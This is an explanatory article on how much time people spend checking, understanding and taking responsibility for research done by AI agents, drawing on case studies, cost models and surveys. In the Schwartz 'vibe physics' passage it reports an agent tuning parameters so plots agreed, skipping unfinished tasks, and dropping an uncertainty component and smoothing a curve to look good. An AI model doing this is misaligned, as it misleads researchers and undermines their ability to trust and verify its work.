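# What It Costs People to Check and Write Up Research Done by AI Agents

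## How research changes when agents do the work and people check it

A research agent is a large language model that can use tools, such as web search or a computer's command line, and that works in a loop: it takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a query, an agent can plan towards a goal, split the work into parts and correct errors as it goes, as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains. Most research goes through roughly the same stages: choosing a question, designing a study, carrying it out, analysing the results, writing them up and presenting them. Agents can now go from the question to the draft with little supervision, which moves the researcher's work towards the end of the project. A person still has to check whether the result is right, understand it, put it in a form that others can follow and take responsibility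 for it. Researchers have only begun to measure how much time and effort this takes.

### A study of voting by mail, done twice

In a 2020 paper, four political scientists, including Andrew Hall of Stanford, asked whether mailing every registered voter a ballot helps one party. Counties in California, Utah and Washington had adopted universal voting by mail in different years, so the researchers used county election results from 1996 to 2018 to compare changes in counties that had switched with changes in counties that had not. Turnout rose by about two percentage points. The Democratic share of the vote rose by less than one point in their most demanding specification, which lets each county follow its own curved trend over time.

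In January 2026 Hall had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, extend the study through 2024. He described the process in a podcast interview, *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* (Grossmann 2026). The chatbot Claude read the old paper and its replication files and wrote a long set of instructions. Claude Code then worked through them in modules, from reproducing the old results to drafting a new paper. It tested each module and reported back, and Hall did little except answer "Yes, continue." The work took less than an hour. Hall posted the paper, and Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then repeated the extension by hand.

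*How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) compares Claude Code's work with Straus's. Claude Code reproduced the 2020 estimates exactly and correctly dated the switch in 29 of 30 California counties, but it failed to collect the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. The missing races hardly changed the main estimate, the effect on the Democratic vote share, which was 0.003 in Claude Code's version and 0.004 in Straus's.

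A change in the law mattered more. The original study counted a California county as voting by mail once it had adopted a statute called the Voter's Choice Act. In 2020 the state mailed a ballot to every voter anyway, and it later made the practice permanent, so adoption of the act no longer identified the counties where everyone received one. Claude Code applied the old definition without questioning it. Hall thought most human research assistants would have done the same. When Straus counted all of California as voting by mail from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 0.009, still under one percentage point but three times the agent's figure. His change also left the three states with no counties that had yet to switch, which removed most of the reason for adding the new elections. A reviewer could check every line of the agent's code without finding this problem.

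Straus had to build the list of adoption dates himself by searching county planning documents for the word "adopt". He first made the same mistake as the agent on Imperial County, because the state's website was confusing, and corrected the date only after reading a press release. This work is tedious, but it teaches a researcher which parts of the data to distrust. Hall had skipped it, but he could still explain the design to Grossmann in detail because he had helped write the 2020 paper and had Straus's audit in front of him. Someone who had only the finished draft would have had to learn all of that separately.

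In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) argue that a person who writes a 200-line script comes to understand it by writing it, while a reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. They argue that reviewing takes more time and effort as the work gets longer and its reasoning gets deeper. The comprehension cost of a piece of work is the time and effort a person needs to understand it well enough to judge, explain or build on it.

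Feng and Liu offer an argument but no measurements, and their argument fits some kinds of work better than others. Straus confirmed the agent's replication with a few lines of code because the correct results were already published. He had no published results to check the agent's new analyses against. In one of them, the paper described a sample limited to California counties that eventually adopted the act, but the code contained elaborate steps to include counties that never did. Straus wrote that working out what had happened would take more effort.

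### What research agents can do in late 2026

Hall's project suited an agent well because it had a narrow question, a known method and tidy public data. Other projects have since handed agents much more of the work. An earlier system, The AI Scientist, released by the company Sakana AI in 2024, generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote machine-learning papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one manuscript from the system passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions.

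Current systems handle more of the research process. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a pipeline that runs from drafting the task to writing the report, with or without a person guiding it. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted a paper that researchers produced with an early version of the pipeline. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes agents that carried out a physics experiment, from choosing the question to assessing the result. A separate safety agent had to approve the work before any experiment began.

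The companies that build the models use them in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. They also still often step in, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

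In the largest trial so far, 936 agents worked for twelve weeks in laboratories that people ran. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that people chose broad themes and each agent typically took one study from literature review to publication. Two Gemini models, which read only the text, scored the agents' papers higher on rigour and lower on novelty than matched human preprints. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one of the 35 laboratories, which had a structured pipeline for replication.

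### Four tasks that go by the name of checking

Checking an agent's work can mean several things, and even reviewing its output involves more than one task. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), agents design protocols by which networked computers reach agreement, while people define the problem, test and review the output, and decide how widely the conclusions apply.

Verification means establishing whether a result is correct and whether the evidence supports the claim made for it. A result can be correct without supporting the claim. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a passing check certifies the artefact checked, such as a proof or a program, but no procedure can decide in general whether that artefact matches the author's claim. In the voting study, the code computed its coefficient correctly, but only someone who knew about California's law could tell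 whether the coefficient still measured the effect of universal voting by mail.

Understanding a result is different from verifying it, since a person can have good grounds for believing a result without being able to say why it holds. The clearest example is a mathematical proof that nobody can follow, even though a computer has checked every step. Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a physics problem for which GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model then found a proof. Four physicists then needed a week to take the proof apart, go over its calculations by hand and write the paper. The article doesn't say how much of that week went to verification, understanding or writing up, and much of the evidence on how much effort checking takes also fails to separate them.

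Either people or agents can write up the research, whether as a paper, a report or a talk. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on networks, Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard to approximate. The authors simplified both results and wrote the manuscript themselves, and GPT-6 Astra proofread it. For *Nearly Optimal Sparse Navigable Graphs in General Metrics* (2026), the authors posed the question and explored the first ideas. GPT-6.1 Sol completed the algorithm and the proofs, and it also helped to draft the text and look for errors.

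Both groups make nearly the same declaration, that they verified the results and take full responsibility, but the work behind the declarations differed. It is hard to simplify a proof without understanding it, so the first disclosure is some evidence that the group understood its proof. The second group may understand its proof just as well, but its statement that it examined and verified the proof doesn't show whether it does.

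The remaining task is taking responsibility, which includes both accepting the blame if the work turns out to be wrong and being answerable for it, meaning able to explain and defend its claims when asked. Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that science has long relied on colleagues being able to question an author who has a reputation to lose. They can question an agent too, but its reply may not reflect how it reached the result, and it faces no consequences for a bad answer. A person can accept the blame for an agent's work by signing it, but to be answerable for it they have to put in the effort to understand it.

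### When the person comes in

How many of these tasks a person is in a position to do depends largely on when that person enters the project.

Under the closest supervision, a person approves each stage. *Vibe physics* describes how the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz took Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum field theory in December 2025. The plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. After some early trouble, he told the agent to do them one at a time, write a summary and let him look before it went on. He caught it moving to the second stage with half of the first undone. He had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so he was about as well placed as anyone to supervise. Even so, the first full draft looked professional to him until he read it closely and found that the agent had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree.

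Hall's project had the same structure, with a stop for approval after every module. The missing elections went unnoticed at every stop because Hall was approving the agent's reports of its own tests. The number of checkpoints is therefore a poor measure of how much checking took place. Mo would require human review when a project moves from one kind of work to another, such as from exploring to testing a hypothesis, and would make it most thorough just before the authors assert a claim.

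A person can also get involved only after the agents have finished. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gave groups of agents a scope, sometimes one topic and sometimes a whole field, and told them to make progress. The agents produced candidate results faster than the researchers could assess them, and the paper reports that too little of the output has been reviewed to say how much of it holds up. Results waiting for a human to read them form a review backlog. Someone who starts at this point must reconstruct all of the reasoning and also choose which results deserve the effort. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist interviewed by Google DeepMind, expects a milder version, in which scientists start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight and can at least make corrections every morning.

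In the loosest arrangement, a person only signs the agents' work. Few researchers would describe their own practice this way, so direct evidence is scarce. The trial with 936 agents was designed to come close to this arrangement. Its human operators supplied hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit the papers. Other people may end up only signing because checking the work is impractical. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) observes that the recorded steps of complex agent systems are too extensive for a person to review, but it still holds researchers responsible for their results.

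People were signing papers they did not fully understand before agents existed. Schwartz points out that graduate students are often listed on papers they cannot fully understand, and that everyone looks to the senior researcher when something is wrong. This works as long as the senior researcher has followed the argument. If an agent takes the student's place and the senior researcher has signed without following the argument, nobody can explain why the paper's claims should hold.

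### What an agent leaves behind

A person who joins late has to work from whatever the agent produced, usually a draft, the code and data, and perhaps a log of commands and outputs or some working notes. Notes can help a lot with checking. Schwartz's agent kept a file for every task and a summary for every stage, and when he made it compare the draft with those files, it often found formulas that did not match. The 936 agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. The link between a number or claim and the run, data or source it came from is called its provenance. Other agents recomputed a selection of headline findings from the saved files, and every one matched the reported result. Maier nonetheless calls interpretation the weakest link in the agents' work, and a ledger of numbers does little to help with interpretation.

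In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public record of 24 research systems, most of them built on language models. The developers of 20 systems had released the code, but only nine had released the execution traces or the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) that another person would need to reproduce a run. For eight systems, the record did not show how the developers had chosen the result they reported, so readers could not judge what other attempts there had been. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs.

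Ordinary coding tools save a transcript of each session, but Feng and Liu note that these transcripts rarely bring together the exact model version, each tool's inputs and outputs, and the files that changed. In the voting study, Claude Code did not record its decisions about data in enough detail. Straus and Hall attribute this partly to their own prompt, which was not specific enough about record-keeping.

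The reasons for abandoning an approach are the easiest thing to lose. Somebody who has spent months on a problem remembers what failed and why, and can save the next person from repeating it. An agent's log may show that it dropped an approach but not why, and sometimes the finished work shows no trace of the choice. When Schwartz asked for a plot with a standard uncertainty band, the agent left out one component because it looked too large, then smoothed the curve, and the plot looked excellent. Mo wants research tools to record what changed and why while the work is under way, since nobody can reconstruct the reasoning afterwards for an agent that tries 10,000 configurations in a night. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* proposes a smaller record that a person could read. It would show whether each claim rests on a formal proof, a computation or no check, and which choices a human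 made.

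## Theoretical models of the cost of checking

How much time a research agent saves depends on how long a person needs to check what it produced. A simple formula shows the relation. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher hands over a share p of a project, measured by the time that share would have taken by hand, and that checking it takes a fraction r of that time. The rest of the project, 1 − p, takes as long as before. If waiting for the agent costs the researcher nothing, then

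speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + pr)

In a project of ten working days with p = 0.8, two days of work must still be done by hand. If checking took no time (r = 0), the project would take those two days and the speed-up would be 5. At r = 0.3, checking adds 2.4 days and the speed-up drops to about 2.3. At r = 0.6, it adds 4.8 days and the speed-up is about 1.5. Delegation stops saving time when r reaches 1.

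Delegating more of the project makes little difference if checking is slow:

| Share delegated | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.8 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| p = 0.95 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| p = 1 | no limit | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job that stays slow limits how fast the whole job can get. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, applies the law to agents that only generate candidates. If writing a candidate takes a fifth of the total time, an agent that writes it 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast. An infinitely fast agent would raise that to 1.25.

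### Why checking takes a newcomer longer

The value of r depends on who does the checking. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it. Delay adds to the work because sources, assumptions and earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct. The paper calls the outstanding work "verification debt" and argues that it starts to build up only when someone relies on an unchecked result for the next step. A speculative idea can wait while nobody builds on it, but once an experimental design rests on it, a late checker has to find the assumption among everything that depends on it and may have to redo some of that work.

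A person who took part from the start has already done some of this work while choosing the question, settling the design and reading interim results. In the formula, those hours are part of 1 − p, the share of the project that the researcher kept. Taking part early therefore lowers both r and p, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much reconstruction it saves.

Feng and Liu describe the reconstruction under the name "verification asymmetry". The checker forms a mental model of the intended computation, traces each step of the agent's work against it, and then decides whether each departure is a harmless variant or a real error. Skipping levels of the reasoning saves time but can let through small errors that compound. Feng and Liu add that judging whether a statistical method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method. They conclude that the researcher does nearly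 as much mental work as without the agent, which would put r close to 1.

The argument explains why checking takes effort, but it doesn't establish such a high value of r. Longer and deeper work takes longer to check, but it also takes longer to do by hand, so r, the ratio between the two, doesn't necessarily rise. Much of the time in research goes on failed attempts, which a checker need not repeat. A person can confirm a solution to an equation by substituting it, however long it took to find. Verification asymmetry applies most where there is no such test, as with the new analyses in Hall's voting study.

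### How much checking is worth doing

So far r has stood for a fixed amount of checking, but people choose how carefully to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the choice as a search for an error that may or may not be there. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the checker finds it after κ minutes on average, and the chance of still having missed it shrinks exponentially with time. Repairing an error that the checker finds costs R minutes, and one that gets through costs c minutes later, often to somebody else. The checker who minimises the total expected time should then spend

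κ × ln(q / q†) minutes, where q† = κ / (c − R),

and should not check at all if q is below the threshold q†.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours, which puts the threshold at about 0.85 percent. Because of the logarithm, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors saves the checker only about 11.5 minutes per draft. The saving is the same whether accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent or from 99 to 99.9, as long as checking is still worthwhile. The share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85 percent, because a sensible checker checks less when the agent is better.

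Under the same formulas, inexperienced checkers take longer and miss more errors, even when they spend the best amount of time on each draft. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error. A checker with κ = 5 should spend about 12 minutes on each draft and will let errors through in 0.85 percent of them. A newcomer who needs four times as long to find an error should spend about 22 minutes and will still let errors through in 3.4 percent of drafts.

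Trusting the agent too much also wastes time. A checker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors need fixing. A study that measures time only until the draft goes out will count this as a gain in productivity.

Lijo's logarithm depends on the assumption that steady looking will eventually turn up any error, and he reports that the logarithm fails under other assumptions about how people find errors. Even then, the over-trusting checker is never slower and never more accurate. His assumption about steady looking poorly fits errors that the draft doesn't reveal, such as the outdated definition in the voting study.

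The model also implies that, even with a perfect draft, the speed-up can't exceed the time the job takes by hand divided by the time spent on instructions, waiting and checking. Lijo applies this limit to GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, and finds that expert review time alone limits GPT-5 to a speed-up of 3.6 times. The benchmark's own estimate, which includes redoing failed work, was between 1.12 and 1.39 times. A newer AI model would fail less often and so come closer to the limit, but the limit rises only if review gets shorter.

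People may also decide not to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses both how much to delegate and how hard to check. For any given level of checking, the worker's net benefit changes linearly with the amount delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can then switch a worker's best choice from doing the task by hand, or checking the AI's output, to delegating without any check. Workers can make this choice without being careless or wrong about the AI, simply because they bear less of the harm from an error than the institution does. The same is true in published research, where much of the harm from a wrong result falls on the people who build on it.

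### Human effort and the new part of a task

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that larger projects won't need proportionally less human attention as agents improve. He treats a task as a series of E small decisions and defines human effort, H, as the total work of telling the agent what is wanted, checking its output, correcting its errors and breaking the task into pieces. Novelty, ν, is the share of decisions for which the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. This is an unusual sense of the word, since a theorem can be new to mathematics even when its statement leaves no doubt about what would count as a proof.

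If each novel decision takes one unit of effort to specify, and checking, correcting and dividing up the task cost c_v, c_c and c_d per decision, then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E.

Doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort. A better agent lowers the four numbers in the bracket, but effort still grows in proportion to the task unless all four are zero, in which case it stops growing. Liang concludes that effort cannot grow at an intermediate rate, such as with the square root of the task's size.

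This result depends mostly on the assumptions that every decision takes a fixed amount of effort and that a constant share of decisions is novel. Liang acknowledges that these assumptions build the proportional growth into the model. The absence of a middle ground also follows from keeping the four numbers constant, although he presents it as something derived from the model. If the numbers shrink as the project goes on, a middle ground appears. If an agent learned during the task, so that the share of novel decisions was inversely proportional to the time elapsed, the effort of instructing it would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang considered this the most likely way for his framework to fail, though in March 2026 he knew of no system that learned this way.

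In research, one instruction can settle hundreds of later choices, which weakens Liang's assumption that each decision needs its own instruction. Liang replies that this reduces the effort by a large factor, but that the effort still grows almost as fast as the task. For the checking term, Liang assumes that a person must inspect some constant fraction of the output, which isn't true where a computer can run tests or check a formal proof. Liang's case is strongest for exploratory work. People often don't know what they want to find out until they see partial results, so they have to stay involved however good the agent is.

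Liang's simulations show where the human effort goes, but they can't test the claims above because they run on the same assumptions. With 30 percent of decisions novel, the weaker of two simulated agents requires 0.84 units of human effort per decision. Liang's settings imply that about 0.49 units go on correcting errors, 0.30 on instructions and 0.05 on checking. The stronger agent requires 0.36 units, of which 0.30 still goes on instructions. Liang chose the effort required for checking rather than measuring it. Feng and Liu's argument suggests it should be higher, in which case checking would take up much more of the total. Surveys and usage logs give some idea of the real shares.

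### Cheap automation and slow verification

Liang's model leaves open why the cost of checking should stay high while everything else gets cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic explanation that covers all work, including research. They give every task two costs. In the simplified version of their model these are

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

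where i is the difficulty of the task for a machine and K is the available computing power, combined with the knowledge that machines can draw on. In the second line, w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's experience and t is the feedback latency, meaning the time before it becomes clear whether the outcome was right. For a compiler error t is a few milliseconds, and for a venture capital investment it is years.

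Companies automate a task when automating it costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget B. More computing power lowers the cost of automation but not of verification, so the set of tasks that agents can do cheaply keeps growing while the set that people can afford to check does not. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the sizes of the two sets the measurability gap. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify form a "runaway risk zone", where using the agents' output unchecked is profitable. If computing power grew without limit, agents could do every task, and the verified share of their work would equal the share that people can afford to verify.

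The second formula divides by experience, so at the same wage a checker with half the experience costs twice as much per task. But experts also charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, hiring a more experienced checker makes verification more expensive. In the model, people build experience through routine work or deliberate practice, and it fades over time. Automating the routine work therefore makes checking more expensive in later years unless people practise deliberately. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

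In the model, the gap widens because computing power appears in only one of Catalini and colleagues' two formulas, and the paper does not estimate either formula from data. The role of feedback latency also needs some defence, because nobody spends the years before the truth comes out checking the work. Catalini and colleagues answer that a person who approves a piece of work remains liable for it until then. This describes a researcher who signs a paper fairly well, because a failed replication may arrive long after publication, but it does not describe the work of checking a derivation, which takes an afternoon. They also accept that some results, such as protein structures and mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to understand.

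### Bottlenecks between the stages of research

In research the output of one task is usually the input of the next, so a slow stage can hold up the others. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, divide research into four stages and write scientific productivity as a product:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

The running example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The first two terms measure how productively the team generates questions and ideas. The third, γ, is the chance that a test of a proposed molecule succeeds, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. A low value at any stage lowers the whole product.

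The bottleneck in this model differs from the one in Amdahl's law because better candidates make each test more productive. If AI raises the chance of success from one test in a hundred to one in ten, productivity rises tenfold even though testing is as slow as before. If an agent instead proposes ten times as many molecules that are no more likely to work, γ and δ don't change and productivity stays the same.

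Agrawal and colleagues expect testing and validation to hold back fields such as biology and materials science, where physical experiments are slow. They cite a 2024 study by Cavalli of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It found that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to validate and interpret its predictions. The example suggests that easier prediction can increase the demand for people to check the results, although AlphaFold only makes predictions and leaves the rest of the project to people.

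Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that people will remain indispensable for roughly the next ten years. They contrast their approach with that of the economist Benjamin Jones, whose 2025 model lets machines replace people task by task. But his model has a similar limit, because the tasks depend on each other. Agrawal and colleagues also report an estimate by another economist, Charles Jones, that automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50 percent. The speed-up formula gives the same answer with p = 1/3 and r = 0.

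### When agents do the checking

One objection to these models is that agents can check each other's work. This would lower r in the speed-up formula, because r counts only human time. With p = 0.8, cutting r from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the speed-up from 1.5 to about 3.6. Checking by agents would also lower c_v in Liang's model and raise δ in the NBER model. Catalini and colleagues allow for it by letting a machine do the verification whenever that is cheaper, which adds computing power to their second formula and removes the reason for the gap to widen. None of the models rules out checking by agents, so the strength of the objection depends on how far r can fall before the checks stop being trustworthy.

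In Lijo's model, agent review could help in two ways. A reviewing agent might lower q by removing errors before a person sees the draft. Removing nine errors in ten saves the person the same 11.5 minutes as before, provided the person knows how good the review was. The agent might also lower κ by making the remaining errors easier to find, either by linking each claim to its source or by marking the doubtful steps. Lowering κ reduces both the number of errors that get through and the total time spent. A list of places to look may therefore be more useful than a verdict that the draft is correct.

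Catalini and colleagues object that an agent checking another agent may miss the same errors, so that the measured cost of verification falls while the work becomes less reliable. They represent this with a penalty for correlated errors, which they assume is much larger than 1 but do not estimate. Its size depends on the agents and the kind of error, and only tests of agent review can determine it. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), a mathematical project that used GPT-5.4 Pro, critiques by the models reduced the number of false claims but missed some errors, and verification still took considerable human effort.

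A correlated error does the most damage when a person accepts the agent's approval without question, because that person then acts like the checker in Lijo's model who trusts too much. Lijo found the same weakness in an AI reviewer that he asked to check short briefs against company filings. When he told it the true error rate, it passed no wrong figures. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the briefs. It missed these errors because it put in less effort, so an agent reviewer that is able to find an error can still miss it through misplaced trust.

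Someone therefore has to find out how reliable the checks are. With the threshold of 0.85 percent from Lijo's example, they would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that drafts no longer need checking. Liang argues that building this trust takes effort in proportion to the task. Lijo's figure doesn't grow with the number of drafts that follow, so a laboratory that runs thousands of similar analyses could spread the auditing effort over all of them. It would have to start again for a new kind of task, and probably for a new model. A one-off research project may never produce 352 comparable drafts.

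Agent review also does little to reduce the part of r spent on understanding the result. A reliable enough reviewing agent could bring r close to zero if the researcher only needs to know that a result is correct. But when the researcher has to explain and defend the result, r can't fall below the effort needed to understand it, and an agent can reduce that effort only by making the work easier to follow.

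Total checking time may rise even if each result takes less time to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that more capable models help with verification but also produce more interconnected material and take researchers into fields they know less well. OpenAI released a long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A month later, while mathematicians were still working through it, the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts.

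## Surveys and usage logs on time spent checking

No large survey has measured r, the time spent checking a task as a fraction of the time it would take by hand. Several ask scientists how much time AI saves them and how much of that time they spend checking. The most direct figures come from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, which Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues (2026) published in September as part of *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech.

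### Checking as a share of the time saved

The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research. Among those who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. Mihai Codreanu, one of the lead authors, gives these figures in Peter Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026). *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, gives 88 percent instead of 89.

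By the scientists' own reports, most of them kept most of the time they saved. 54 percent spent a quarter or less of it on checking, including 11 percent who spent a tenth or less, so the median respondent falls between a tenth and a quarter. If that person saved seven hours, checking would take between 42 minutes and 1.75 hours, leaving 5.25 to 6.3 hours. The survey figures don't give an upper limit for the other 46 percent, but someone who spent half of the seven hours on checking would still keep 3.5 hours.

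This arithmetic treats the seven hours as the saving before checking. If respondents had already subtracted their checking time, they keep all seven. For a scientist who spends a quarter of the saved time on checking, r is 0.25 if the seven hours include the checking and 0.2 if they don't, assuming that writing instructions and waiting take no time. Feng and Liu's argument implies a value close to 1, far above both.

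One likely reason is that most of these scientists use AI for parts of projects that they direct themselves. They use language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. A scientist who asks for a plot of her own data knows what the data contain and roughly what the plot should look like, so she has little to reconstruct. The survey provides little evidence on how long checking takes when someone first sees a project as an agent's finished draft.

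Checking also covers a broad range of work in the survey. Codreanu told Gamble that it means reviewing a proof or code in mathematics or computer science, and testing in a laboratory in the health and life sciences. Health and life scientists reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. Some of that time is hard to attribute to using AI, because a laboratory would also have to test a colleague's hypothesis.

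However, more hypotheses do mean more testing, and 41 percent of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. These hypotheses have no results to review yet, so they are more like the untested molecules in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model than a review backlog. Codreanu and colleagues didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, but Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, which would leave laboratories to choose among them. He also expects people to keep checking as models improve, at least in the short and medium term, because replication and expert judgement are part of how science works.

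The researchers recruited their sample through online panels, and Peter Hall notes that frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Nearly half the respondents use AI every day. Heavy users probably save more time than other scientists, so seven hours may be too high for the profession as a whole. It is harder to guess how heavy use affects the share spent checking. Practice might help people spot errors faster, but familiarity might also make them check less.

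### Follow-up requests in ChatGPT

Codreanu and colleagues also analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, mainly to find out which tasks people used it for. In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used the company's logs to study what scientists do after the model answers. They examined more than half a million messages, including some to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, from 1,819 academic scientists on a plan that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more scientific expertise.

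The rate was similar across the tasks with the most follow-up. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, gives 38 percent for writing and communication, and 34 percent each for research software and the analysis of evidence and theory.

Follow-up requests are a poor measure of checking. If a scientist asks for a shorter abstract, the request counts as a follow-up even though nothing was wrong with the longer one. If she runs the code on her own computer, looks up a reference or shows the result to a colleague, the log doesn't record it. So when there is no follow-up, she may have checked the result thoroughly or not at all.

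The higher rate for expert requests may also have several explanations. Scientists may need to ask more questions before they are satisfied with an answer that takes expertise to judge. The model may also get expert requests wrong more often, or the scientists may have had trouble explaining what they wanted. To protect privacy, OpenAI sorted the messages with an automatic classifier and did not read them. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese account of Nature's report on the study, points out that nobody could check the classification by hand.

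The logs are more informative about who supplies the ideas. About 68 percent of the scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. In about 35 percent of the messages about ideas, the scientist asked for help with a specific question of their own. In another 36 percent the scientist asked the model to improve an existing idea, and in 23 percent to propose the research question itself. The remaining 6 percent fitted none of these descriptions. Liao and colleagues add that scientists often ask for proposals while still exploring a direction, but usually supply the idea themselves once they are working on a specific question.

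So in roughly seven out of ten of these messages, the scientist already had a question or an idea before using the model, which makes the model's answer easier to check. When the model proposes the question, the scientist must also find out whether it is worth asking and whether somebody has already answered it. Liao told Nature that it is still unknown how many of the model's ideas end up in papers.

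OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the participants. The most common difficulty, chosen by 45.4 percent, was the time needed to check and correct the model's output. This is much lower than the 89 percent in the Google and MIT survey, but the questions differ, since people can spend time checking without considering it a problem. Participants also estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken about 1.9 times as long without AI. Among eight activities, the ratio was highest for research software, at 2.83, and lowest for research administration, at 1.35. Because the question held quality constant, the time with AI should include checking and correcting. Scientists followed up on about a third of their software requests, yet software had the largest estimated time saving, so frequent corrections evidently don't use up the time saved, at least as they perceive it.

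Google and OpenAI both sell the tools that these studies describe, and all three authors of the ChatGPT study work for OpenAI or receive payment from it. The companies have more reason to publicise large time savings than to publicise how long their products take to check, so the figures on checking are somewhat more trustworthy than those on time saved. OpenAI's participants had also applied for free access to its models, so they were already interested in using AI.

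### How well people judge the time they save

Both surveys depend on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes on the ChatGPT study, says that people are poor judges of their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse than most.

The best evidence for his view comes from METR, which studies the capabilities of AI systems. In early 2025 it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, measured how long their tasks took with and without AI tools, and asked them afterwards how much time the tools had saved. The tools had slowed them down, and on average the developers overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates with the results of a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure.

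An error of that size would matter a great deal in the surveys of scientists. Work that would take 1.9 times as long without AI takes about 47 percent less time with it, and subtracting 40 percentage points leaves a saving of about 7 percent. There is no good reason to apply the correction directly, because the trial covered a few experts using the tools of early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. The slowdown itself is probably out of date, but people may still misestimate their savings, because better tools don't by themselves make it easier to imagine how long a task would have taken without them.

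METR ran another trial in late 2025 and warns that the choice of tasks makes it hard to estimate an overall productivity gain from either trial. People take on different work when they have AI, so researchers have to decide whether to test the tasks people would have done without it or the ones they do now. METR suspects its own tasks were somewhere in between.

The same problem led METR to ask about value as well as speed in a survey published in May 2026. Between February and April, it asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected this gap. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would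 have taken far longer by hand but does little for the project.

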